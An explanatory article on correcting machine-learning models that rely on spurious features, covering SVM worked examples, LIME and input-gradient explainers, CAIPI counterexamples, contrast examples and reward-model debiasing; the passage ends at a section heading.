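# Model-agnostic and model-specific methods for steering a learner away from spurious features

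## Spurious features and the corrections a person can give

A spurious feature is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. A feature is any part of the input that a model can use, such as a word in a message or a patch of an image, and the label is the answer the model should learn to give. A relevant feature has a connection with the label that also holds outside the training data. A model that relies on a spurious feature can be accurate on all the data its makers have collected and then fail in use. Researchers also use the terms "shortcut", "confounder" and "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on the facial expressions of its questioners.

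In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but its predictions were based partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism class.

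Anyone who reads the posts can see that the word "Posting" is no evidence of atheism, but it is difficult to get that judgement into the model. Researchers proposed several ways to do it between 2007 and 2019. One is to add altered copies of training examples, which works with any learner because it changes only the data. Other methods work only with a particular type of learner, such as constraining the weights of a support vector machine or penalising a neural network's sensitivity to particular inputs.

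### Relevance depends on the task

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task as well as the data. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, illustrate this with photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's characteristics are spurious. The correlation between bird and background exists in the world, so a larger sample of photographs would still contain it. Other correlations come from the way people collected the data. For example, if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts the label only in that dataset.

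Formal definitions disagree about whether a spurious feature must add information about the target during training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the spurious feature to carry information about the target in training that the relevant ("core") feature lacks, and to carry none in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) instead assumes that the label depends only on the core feature, so the spurious feature is redundant once the core feature is known. The broader definition at the top of this section covers both cases. It needs to, because models still go wrong in the examples below, where the core feature is practically sufficient to determine the label.

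### Labels that fit two rules

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy colour dataset in which either of two rules predicts every label. The images are 5×5 pixels, with four possible colours and two classes. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels have the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds. A model can reach perfect accuracy with the corner rule, the top-row rule, or a mixture of the two.

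No number of labels from this source can separate the two rules, because both give the same outputs for every training image, and the training loss (the number that training drives down) depends only on those outputs and the labels. A held-out test set of the same kind can't separate them either. A learner would need images for which one rule gives the correct label and the other doesn't. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes the rate of such "bias-conflicting" examples as something a learner can exploit to avoid spurious features, but that rate is zero in the toy colour data.

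The outcome then depends on the learner. Ross and colleagues' neural network consistently learned the corner rule, whatever its random starting weights. They point out that four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, which may make the top-row rule harder to learn. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) gave the same task to a linear classifier that favours solutions with few nonzero weights, using inputs that record which pairs of pixels match in colour. It tended to learn the top-row rule, because that rule needs fewer nonzero weights with these inputs. Neither rule is spurious in itself. Teso and Kersting declared each rule relevant in turn and checked whether corrections moved the model towards it.

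Decoy MNIST, also by Ross and colleagues, has a definite right answer. It adds a grey 4×4-pixel patch to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the patch encodes the digit y as 255 − 25y, so a 0 has a white patch (255) and a 9 has a dark one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. Their network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test with ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% in training and 55% on the test with Decoy MNIST. Before the test, the only visible sign of the problem was the higher training score, which looks like an improvement. Random guessing would score about 10% on the test, so the network had also learned something about the shapes of the digits.

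Realistic data are rarely this clean, but the ambiguity persists. *FiLoRA* (2026) compares how well relevant and spurious features separate the labels in several datasets and finds only marginal differences. In several cases the spurious features do as well or better. More data can help where some examples contradict the shortcut. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained on labels alone often disagreed with one another on test examples, but agreed more as the training set grew. The paper interprets this as evidence that such models can slowly infer the true reasons if the dataset is large enough.

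### The linear support vector machine

Several of the methods were designed for the support vector machine (SVM), whose linear form is simple enough to solve by hand. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a constant called the bias. The sign of the score is the predicted label, +1 or −1. Many choices of w and b may separate the same training points. The SVM, as described in *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995), takes the one with the widest margin, or gap between the two classes. If every training point must satisfy y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, where y is its label, the margin is 2/‖w‖ wide (‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector). The widest margin therefore comes from the shortest weight vector, and training minimises ½‖w‖² under those constraints. The points where y(w·x + b) = 1 are the support vectors,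 and they alone determine the solution.

Perfect separation is often impossible. The soft-margin SVM gives each training point i a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall short of 1, and charges for it:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every i.

The number C sets the price of slack. A large C makes violations expensive.

### A shared example

Two training points are enough to show how an SVM comes to use a spurious feature. The point (1, 2) has label +1 and the point (−1, −2) has label −1. The first feature is relevant, the second is spurious, and there is no bias term. Both constraints then reduce to the same inequality:

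w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1.

The weights (1, 0), which use only the relevant feature, and (0, 0.5), which use only the spurious one, both satisfy the inequality, so the labels don't rule out either. The SVM takes the smallest weights that satisfy it, w = (0.2, 0.4), which point in the direction of (1, 2). Their length is about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for (0, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0). Allowing slack doesn't change the solution as long as C is at least 0.1. The spurious feature gets twice the weight of the relevant one only because its values are twice as large.

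Now take a test point (1, −2) whose true label is +1. The relevant feature is unchanged, but the spurious one has changed sign. The score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.6, so the SVM misclassifies the point. With weights w₁ and w₂, the score is w₁ − 2w₂, so a correction fixes this prediction only if it makes w₁ more than twice as large as w₂.

The example applies beyond SVMs. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression without a bias term or regularisation, trained by gradient descent on separable data, converges to the direction of the maximum-margin solution. Convergence is generally very slow, but here it is immediate. Starting from zero weights, every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the test point is misclassified from the first step on.

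The result does not depend on having only two points. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves that a maximum-margin linear classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if few enough training examples contradict the shortcut, and a scaling factor and the number of input dimensions are large enough. This happens because that solution has the smaller norm. For neural networks, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) attributes part of the same behaviour to "availability", the ease with which a model can extract a feature. Networks can rely on the more available of two features even when it is less predictive. The doubled values in the shared example are a crude linear counterpart of availability.

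### Two explainers

A person has to see a model's reasons before correcting them. An explainer is a procedure that reports which input features drove a prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many copies of the input, each with random parts removed, such as words from a text or patches from an image, and records the model's output f(z) for each copy z. It then fits a simple linear model g by minimising the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where the factor π(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. At most K features may have a nonzero weight in g, so that a person can read the result. A positive weight means that the feature's presence pushed the prediction towards the class in question, and a negative weight means that it pushed the prediction away. LIME needs only the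 model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

An input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input feature. A large value means a small change in the feature would change the output noticeably. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is w. In the shared example, the explanation is therefore (0.2, 0.4) at every point, which shows the problem directly. A neural network's gradient varies with the input. The method requires a differentiable model, and the gradients can be close to zero far from the decision boundary, even for features that matter.

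Ross and colleagues compared LIME with input gradients. When their network mistook a 7 in Decoy MNIST for a 3, both explainers highlighted the patch in the corner. An explanation on that dataset took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with gradients, a difference that determines whether one can explain a whole dataset at every training step. The explainers disagreed in another test, where Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours so that either set of features predicted the label. Removing the flower features from the test data cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, showing that the network depended on them. The gradients revealed this dependence, but LIME identified only one important feature, from the tumour records, so a person looking at its output would have had nothing to correct. LIME's random sampling also makes its explanations vary from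 run to run; Teso and Kersting ran it ten times per prediction and kept the features that appeared most often. However, sampling also works with categorical inputs and with models that have no gradient, as Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023) note in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*.

### Three kinds of correction

A correction is a person's feedback on an explanation. Teso and Kersting ask for one when a model is "right for the wrong reasons", meaning its prediction is correct but its explanation is not. If the prediction is wrong, they ask only for the right label.

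A person can correct a learner by marking which of the features highlighted by an explanation should not matter. Ross and colleagues record this judgement in an annotation mask, a table with a row for each example and a column for each feature, in which a 1 means that the feature should be irrelevant to that example. The mask is specific to each example because a feature can matter in one context and not in another. The weakness of this correction is that it rules out a feature without indicating what to use instead. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even with the headers, including the word "Posting", removed from the newsgroup posts, their classifier picked up the names of prolific posters.

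A person can also point out the evidence for a label, rather than the features to ignore. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight "rationales", phrases in a film review that showed why someone should see the film or avoid it. Rationales are meant to ease what they call the credit assignment problem. Any of the hundreds of words in a review could be responsible for its label, and a learner ordinarily needs a lot of data to work out which ones are. Annotators can mark rationales without seeing any explanation from a model. But an unmarked phrase may still be relevant, because the guidelines told annotators they didn't have to mark everything.

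A person can rank features by importance without referring to a particular example. *The Constrained Weight Space SVM* (Small, Wallace and colleagues, 2011) lets an expert rank words by how strongly they suggest a favourable review, for instance "terrific" first, then "lively", "muddy" and "terrible". One short list applies to the whole model, which suited the paper's application, screening medical abstracts, because doctors were reluctant to annotate every document. A ranking is also the weakest of these corrections for a spurious feature, since it can place the feature below another without requiring its weight to be zero.

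In the shared example, a person could say that the second feature should not count, that the first feature is the reason for the label, or that the first should weigh more than the second. These similar-sounding corrections constrain w₁ and w₂ differently.

### Two senses of "model-agnostic"

The term "model-agnostic" can describe an explainer or a method for feeding corrections back into the model. Ribeiro and colleagues call their explainer, LIME, model-agnostic because it treats the model as a black box. A feedback method is model-agnostic if it works with any learner, which in practice means that it changes only the training data. From here on, "model-agnostic" has this second meaning unless it describes an explainer.

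The method used to find a spurious feature and the method used to correct it can each be model-agnostic or model-specific, independently of the other. For example, a person can find the feature with LIME and then reduce its influence with a gradient penalty, which requires a differentiable model. A person can also find it with input gradients and then add counterexamples, copies of training examples with the spurious feature altered, which would work equally well for a decision tree. Teso and Kersting chose counterexamples because they aren't tied to a type of model or explainer, but acknowledged that the model-specific alternatives "may be more effective in practice".

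## Counterexamples added to the training data

A counterexample changes the spurious feature but keeps the label, so adding counterexamples to the training data weakens the correlation between the feature and the label. A model that relies on the feature then makes errors on the training set.

The best-known version is CAIPI, an algorithm by Teso and Kersting that uses the LIME explainer.

### How CAIPI works

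CAIPI extends active learning, in which an algorithm selects the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. It starts with a small set of labelled examples, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a limit on the number of rounds. Each round has six steps:

1. Query: the algorithm selects an informative example x from the pool, for instance the one closest to the decision boundary.
2. Prediction: the current model predicts a label for x.
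3. Explanation: an explainer lists the components of x, such as words or image patches, that drove the prediction.
4. Correction: the user checks the label and the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the components that should not have mattered.
5. Conversion: for each marked component, the algorithm makes c counterexamples, which are copies of x with the same label and that component altered.
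6. Retraining: the algorithm adds x and its counterexamples to the labelled set and fits the model again.

The number of counterexamples per marked component, c, depends on the application. If a user marks four components and c is 5, a single correction produces 20 new training examples.

Teso and Kersting list three ways to alter a component. The algorithm can randomise it, replace it with a specific alternative value, or copy its value from another training example of the same class. Copying gives a realistic value but fails if the whole class shares the spurious value. In the shared example, the only positive training point is (1, 2), so copying the second feature from the positive class would return the same 2.

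The loop depends on people noticing when a model's predictions rest on the wrong reasons. Teso and Kersting tested this with 17 undergraduates, who followed three learning sessions of a classifier for 3×3 black-and-white images. The predictions and labels were identical in all three sessions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. That share was 65% when explanations came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when they never did. The sample is small and the rule involved only two pixels, so the study provides little evidence about explanations of real images or documents.

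In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, an earlier version of the same work, Teso and Kersting (2018) point out that explanations can also mislead users, because a barely trained model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and draw attention to irrelevant parts of an example. They suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds. In their own tests of the loop, they avoided this problem by simulating a user whose corrections were always correct and complete. For less reliable users, they propose giving the counterexamples a lower weight in training.

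### Why counterexamples change the weights

Teso and Kersting explain the effect for a linear SVM that separates the training data. Suppose the algorithm has made several counterexamples from an example with label y. Each counterexample x̄ adds a constraint of the usual form:

y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1.

Only the constraints that hold with equality influence the solution, because the support vectors alone determine it. Take two counterexamples x̄ and x̄′ that both lie on the margin. They have the same label, so they must also have the same score, and subtracting one score from the other gives

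w·(x̄ − x̄′) = 0.

If two counterexamples, or one counterexample and the original example, lie on the margin and differ only in the altered component, the weight vector is orthogonal to the direction in which that component varies. When the component is a single numerical feature, its weight is therefore zero. One could set this weight to zero directly in a linear model, but not in a model without such weights. Counterexamples only approximate the constraint, since nothing guarantees that two of them will lie on the margin.

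In the shared example, the training points (1, 2) with label +1 and (−1, −2) with label −1 gave the weights (0.2, 0.4). If a user marks the second feature as irrelevant and the algorithm reverses its sign, the counterexample is (1, −2) with label +1. The constraints are now

w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two constraints gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (1, 0). The original point and the counterexample both lie on the margin, and their difference, (0, 4), is orthogonal to the weights. The margin shrinks from about 4.5 to 2, which is why training the SVM on the original data did not produce these weights. The counterexample is the same as the test point from the previous section, but the new weights also correctly classify (1, −10) and any other point whose first feature has the correct sign.

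The result depends on how far the algorithm alters the feature. If the SVM allows slack, it also depends on the number of copies. The table gives the exact solutions for several cases and each one's score for the test point (1, −2), which should be positive.

| Counterexamples with label +1 | Slack | Weights | Score of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not allowed | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| (1, 3) | not allowed | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
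| (1, 1) | not allowed | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | not allowed | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −2) | not allowed | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −2) | C = 0.1 | (0.3, 0.2) | −0.1 |
| (1, −2), two copies | C = 0.1 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| (1, −2), three copies | C = 0.1 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.9 |

Adding the counterexample (1, 3) does not change the weights, because the old weights already give it a score of 1.4. If the counterexample is (1, 1) instead, it lies on the margin but the original point does not, so the orthogonality argument doesn't apply and the spurious feature keeps half the weight. A randomly chosen value may therefore have no effect, and adding several counterexamples raises the chance that at least one does.

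With C = 0.1, the SVM limits the influence of each training point, and the two original points outweigh a single counterexample. A second copy of the counterexample reduces the spurious feature's weight to zero. A third makes it negative, so the model treats a high value of the feature as evidence against the label. This overcorrection also occurs in larger models.

Altering one component at a time can fail if several components carry the same signal. Suppose the shared example had three spurious features instead of one, with the positive point at (1, 2, 2, 2) and the negative point its mirror image. Three counterexamples, each reversing one spurious feature, would give weights of about (0.43, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29). The SVM would still misclassify a positive point on which all three features had changed sign. A single counterexample that reverses all three would give weights of (1, 0, 0, 0).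 How the explainer divides the input into components therefore matters. If the shortcut is an image patch, the whole patch is a better component than a pixel.

### The same corrections on two SVMs

Teso and Kersting's test on the toy colour dataset used one input feature for each of the 300 pairs of pixels. The simulated user treated either the corner rule or the top-row rule as correct and marked every highlighted pixel that this rule doesn't use. For each marked pixel, the algorithm made counterexamples with all the alternative colours consistent with the label.

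Teso and Kersting ran this test with two kinds of SVM. The standard L2 SVM minimises the sum of the squared weights, while an L1 SVM minimises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. To measure the effect, they compared the pixels in LIME's explanations with the pixels in the correct rule. They also split the learned weight vector into a multiple of the ideal weights for the corner rule, a multiple of those for the top-row rule, and a remainder.

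The corrections had little effect on the L2 SVM, which continued to put weight on both rules. Without corrections, the L1 SVM tended towards the top-row rule. It moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections favoured that rule, and learned the top-row rule faster when they favoured that one. Teso and Kersting report these results as learning curves without summary figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

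Their explanation is that each rule involves only a few of the 300 features, and an L2 SVM is poorly suited to learning such a concept because it can satisfy the additional constraints and still use both rules. In the shared example, both SVMs respond to the counterexample (1, −2). The L1 SVM's weights change from (0, 0.5), which rely entirely on the spurious feature, to (1, 0). The L2 SVM fails only when it can spread its weight across many features.

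CAIPI is model-agnostic in that any learner can train on its counterexamples, but some learners can fit them and still rely on the shortcut. The benefit isn't limited to sparse linear models, since the same kind of counterexample greatly improved a neural network in a test on clothing images with misleading grey patches.

### Random forests and the limits of more feedback

Slany's (2025) doctoral thesis on CAIPI, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, examines how counterexamples affect a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree splits the training data on one feature at a time. Slany argues that counterexamples never lower the probability that a split uses a relevant feature, and can raise it. They also make the decision boundary more likely to change, but a change does not necessarily improve accuracy.

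The argument uses an upper bound on a random forest's error:

ρ̄(1 − s²)/s²,

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two trees and s, called strength, is the expected probability that a tree gives the right answer. Counterexamples repeat the same relevant values, so they don't make the trees less alike. They increase s only if the example they come from resembles the rest of the data. A counterexample made from an outlier can therefore change the forest without lowering the bound.

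In the proofs, Slany assumes that the irrelevant features are uncorrelated with the label, whereas a spurious feature is by definition correlated with it in the training data. The result about splits therefore does not directly apply to shortcuts. The claim that counterexamples may fail to improve accuracy is easier to apply to them, and Slany tested it in a simulation.

The simulation used four tabular datasets, on credit risk, income, diabetes and heart disease. Slany replaced the real labels with ones computed from a known formula plus random noise, so that it was certain which features were relevant. A forest of 100 trees started with 10 random examples and went through 100 rounds. Whenever a prediction was right for the wrong reasons, the algorithm added 0, 1, 3 or 5 counterexamples. It sampled them from a cluster of examples similar to the query and randomised their irrelevant features.

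Slany also tried a filter for outliers. It adds no counterexamples if the median distance between the query and the other examples exceeds a threshold, and five otherwise. The table gives the false-positive rate followed by the false-negative rate, in per cent. Each figure is the average of the best value from each of five runs.

| Dataset | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
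| Credit risk | 7.2 / 4.1 | 9.1 / 3.4 | 9.5 / 3.8 | 8.4 / 4.6 | 6.7 / 4.3 |
| Income | 2.0 / 35.8 | 2.8 / 32.8 | 2.2 / 29.7 | 1.3 / 32.1 | 2.0 / 35.8 |
| Diabetes | 7.8 / 30.4 | 4.9 / 29.8 | 2.5 / 31.3 | 5.8 / 26.9 | 4.4 / 31.4 |
| Heart disease | 17.2 / 11.4 | 15.4 / 11.1 | 16.4 / 9.8 | 17.2 / 7.8 | 14.9 / 6.8 |

Adding five counterexamples lowered the error rate in five of the eight comparisons, and adding three often worked better than adding five. The explanations didn't reliably improve either. On the income data, none of the correct positive predictions had a correct explanation, however many counterexamples were added.

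The filter lowered the error rate in five of eight comparisons with runs that used five unfiltered counterexamples. This is weak evidence that the filter helps, because Slany chose the threshold by searching for the best result, and the runs varied a lot. For example, the runs on the credit data without counterexamples had a false-positive rate of 7.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points. On the income data, the filtered runs had the same error rates as the runs without counterexamples, which suggests that the filter blocked nearly all the counterexamples.

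Randomising features can also produce combinations that would never occur in reality. Slany therefore used generative models to make more plausible counterexamples. For images, Slany used variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. For tables, Slany used large language models to generate new rows under logical constraints. Slany reports that the generated counterexamples improved CAIPI's performance in image classification and extended CAIPI to tabular data.

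A user's correction can also have so little weight in the training data that the retrained model does not reflect it, which Slany calls "catastrophic feedback forgetting". In the shared example, adding more ordinary data makes the correction less effective. With C = 0.1, five copies of each original point and one counterexample (1, −2), the weights are (0.36, 0.32) and the test point's score is −0.28. The score was −0.1 with one copy of each original point.

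Adding ever more counterexamples does not solve the problem of forgetting, because they would eventually outweigh the original data. Slany instead proposes HyXIML, which combines the model's predictions with inferences from a probabilistic logic program, so corrections no longer depend on the training data alone. Slany reports that HyXIML counteracts forgetting more effectively than CAIPI.

### Edited text and reward models

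In text classification, the same idea is called counterfactual data augmentation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traces its use to Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) and to earlier efforts to remove gender bias from language models. It also notes, citing Joshi and He (2022), that edits that don't target a specific feature can be ineffective because they lack diversity. If the edits change only some of the features a model could exploit, the model can still learn to use the rest from the training data.

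Much of the recent work concerns reward models. A reward model gives a score R to a response to a prompt, and developers use it to train language models towards responses that people prefer. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person chose one and rejected the other. The usual training loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ converts Δ into a probability. If people tended to choose longer or better formatted responses, the model can learn to reward length or formatting.

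Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature and collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. Reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. On these pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The bias in the reward models' training data was often modest. For instance, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

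To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, keeping the preference label the same. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, were essentially unchanged.

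However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the original models had not favoured these features more than people did. The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely because the feature always appears in the rejected response. The model can therefore learn to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it, as the SVM did with three copies of the counterexample. Balancing the data would require pairs in which the feature appears in the chosen response.

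*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a method that does not require a list of spurious features. A language model identifies the qualities that make a response good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites responses to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The worse versions resemble the contrast examples in the next section because they remove relevant evidence.

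Crome discourages shortcuts with a second type of pair. It combines two responses with an unrelated question, for example two answers about baking bread with a question about tax law. Neither answers the question, so the pair gets the label "tie", and any difference in score must come from something irrelevant. The loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. Unlike the pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, these ask the model to be indifferent to a feature and not to dislike it.

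Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. They trained a model based on Gemma-2-9B to compare two responses directly, and its average accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of language model and training method, but it was less accurate than RRM on ordinary chat in five of them and on difficult chat questions in three.

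Crome was also tested on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of inputs without changing their meaning. With the same Gemma model, Crome outperformed the alternatives on 21 of 23 such changes, although it had not been trained on any of them. Leaving out the tie pairs made Crome less robust, so teaching the model what is relevant was not enough by itself.

RewardExplainer (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restores the loop of explanation and correction. A language model, the explainer, proposes a reason why a reward model preferred one response to another, such as a particular habit of phrasing. The system tests the reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. The explainer then trains on the results.

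With one reward model, this training increased the share of proposed reasons that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. More than half still failed at least one test, so the testing step is important. He et al. then select the reasons that seem unrelated to quality, insert the corresponding behaviour into rejected responses, and fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs. They report that the model exploits superficial features less and largely keeps its general performance. The inserted behaviour again appears only in rejected responses, so the risk of overcorrection remains.

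*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited responses to weight the training pairs, without adding them to the training set. It simplifies the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen response and measures how much this changes Δ. A large change suggests that the model's preference depends on style, so the pair gets less weight. The weight is 1 minus the average change, with a further deduction if the preference reverses, but never less than 0.1. For example, if the edits change Δ by 0.6 on average and never reverse the preference, the pair has a weight of 0.4.

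On RM-Bench, which tests reward models with subtle errors and differences in style, Liu and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of a model based on Qwen3-4B from 69.0% to 73.1% overall, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard questions. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, from 72.2% to 74.2% overall. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the edited responses, so the experiment doesn't show which use of the edits is better. Their method also needs access to the loss during training, so it is less model-agnostic than CAIPI.

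When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. Weights computed from a model that has not yet learned a shortcut don't usefully identify the examples that encourage it. This supports CAIPI's repeated cycle of explanation and retraining, and the advice to wait some rounds before showing explanations to a user.

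### Costs

Adding five counterexamples for every original example makes the training set six times as large, and CAIPI also refits the model after each round. Refitting takes little computation for a small SVM, but it can be the largest part of the computation for a large neural network. Teso and Kersting suggested in 2018 that it may be more efficient to generate only the counterexamples that would influence the current model, but left this to future work. In the shared example, such a rule would skip (1, 3), which the SVM already classifies correctly and outside the margin.

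The harder requirement is knowing how to alter the feature. A grey patch in the corner of an image is easy to randomise because the rest of the image stays the same. Text is more difficult because shortening a response can remove information and adding jargon can make it less clear, so the original label may no longer be right.

Work on reward models deals with the unintended changes that editing introduces in several ways, none of them complete. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite each response twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it again, and compare the two rewritten versions so that both contain whatever other changes rewriting introduces. Liu and colleagues use fixed editing rules and discard edits that change too much, but acknowledge that the remaining edits may still lose useful content or leave part of the shortcut in place. Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases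 as pairs labelled as ties and found them less effective on RewardBench than pairing existing responses with an unrelated question. They point out that a paraphrase can accidentally change the substance of a response, whereas changing the question requires no further editing of the responses.

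## Contrast examples built from highlighted evidence

A contrast example is a copy of a training example with relevant evidence removed. A model should classify it less confidently than the original. Counterexamples alter the spurious feature instead.

Zaidan and colleagues introduced contrast examples in 2007 to train a linear SVM on film reviews with highlighted rationales. The algorithm makes one contrast example per rationale by deleting the highlighted phrase from the review. A contrast example needs no label. A favourable review with one compliment deleted may still be favourable, but it should score lower than the full review.

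### The contrast constraint

Let x be a training example with label y, and let v be one of its contrast examples. Besides the usual constraint y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, the SVM must satisfy

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ,

where μ is the smallest acceptable gap between the two scores. If the label is +1, the original must score at least μ higher than the contrast example. If the label is −1, it must score at least μ lower. The bias b cancels because both scores include it.

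Annotators make mistakes, so the contrast constraints also allow slack, at a separate price C_contrast:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + C_contrast Σ ξᵢⱼ,

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and yᵢ w·(xᵢ − vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ).

Here vᵢⱼ is the jth contrast example made from xᵢ, and the slack variables must be nonnegative. Zaidan and colleagues advise setting C_contrast below C if the contrast examples are noisier than the training examples.

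Ordinary SVM software can solve this problem. Dividing the contrast constraint by μ gives

yᵢ w·(xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ,

which is the usual constraint for a training point at (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ with label yᵢ. One can therefore add this point, a "pseudoexample", to the training set and weight it by C_contrast. The bias needs one precaution. A common way to include a bias is to give every example an extra feature equal to 1, whose weight then serves as b. The original and the contrast example both have a 1 in that position, so their difference, and hence the pseudoexample, must have a 0.

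For the film reviews, each feature records whether a particular word is present. A pseudoexample therefore has nonzero values only for words in the deleted phrase that occur nowhere else in the review.

### A floor under the relevant weight

In the shared example, suppose an annotator highlights the first feature of the point (1, 2). Removing it gives v = (0, 2), and x − v = (1, 0), so the contrast constraint becomes

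w₁ ≥ μ.

The negative point (−1, −2) leads to the same inequality. The SVM now finds the shortest weight vector with w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ ≥ μ. The original weights (0.2, 0.4) already satisfy both if μ is at most 0.2. For μ between 0.2 and 1, the solution is (μ, (1 − μ)/2), which gives the test point (1, −2) a score of 2μ − 1. The SVM classifies it correctly only if μ exceeds 0.5.

| μ | Weights | Score of (1, −2) | Score of (1, −10) |
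|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | −3.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0 | −2 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The constraint sets a minimum weight for the relevant feature but still allows weight on the spurious one. The spurious weight shrinks only because the relevant feature now supplies more of the required score and the SVM minimizes the length of the weight vector. With μ = 0.8, enough spurious weight remains to misclassify (1, −10), whereas the counterexample (1, −2) reduced that weight to zero.

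Choosing μ is difficult for the same reason the shortcut is hard to notice. Zaidan and colleagues chose μ, C and C_contrast by cross-validation, testing each combination on held-out training data. In the shared example, cross-validation would give no basis for choosing 0.8 over 0.2 unless some of the data contradicted the shortcut.

Choosing μ is harder still because it also affects the penalty for slack. Each unit by which w₁ falls short of the floor adds a penalty of C_contrast/μ, so a larger μ raises the floor but weakens the penalty for missing it. With one contrast example, C_contrast = 0.4 and no slack on the original points, μ = 1 gives weights of (0.52, 0.24) and a barely correct test score of 0.04. Raising μ to 2 gives weights of (0.36, 0.32) and an incorrect score of −0.28.

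The method also depends on the annotator leaving the shortcut out of the rationale. If the annotator highlights both features, the contrast example is (0, 0) and the constraint becomes w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ μ. For any μ up to 1, the original constraint already guarantees this, so the weights don't change.

### The film review experiment

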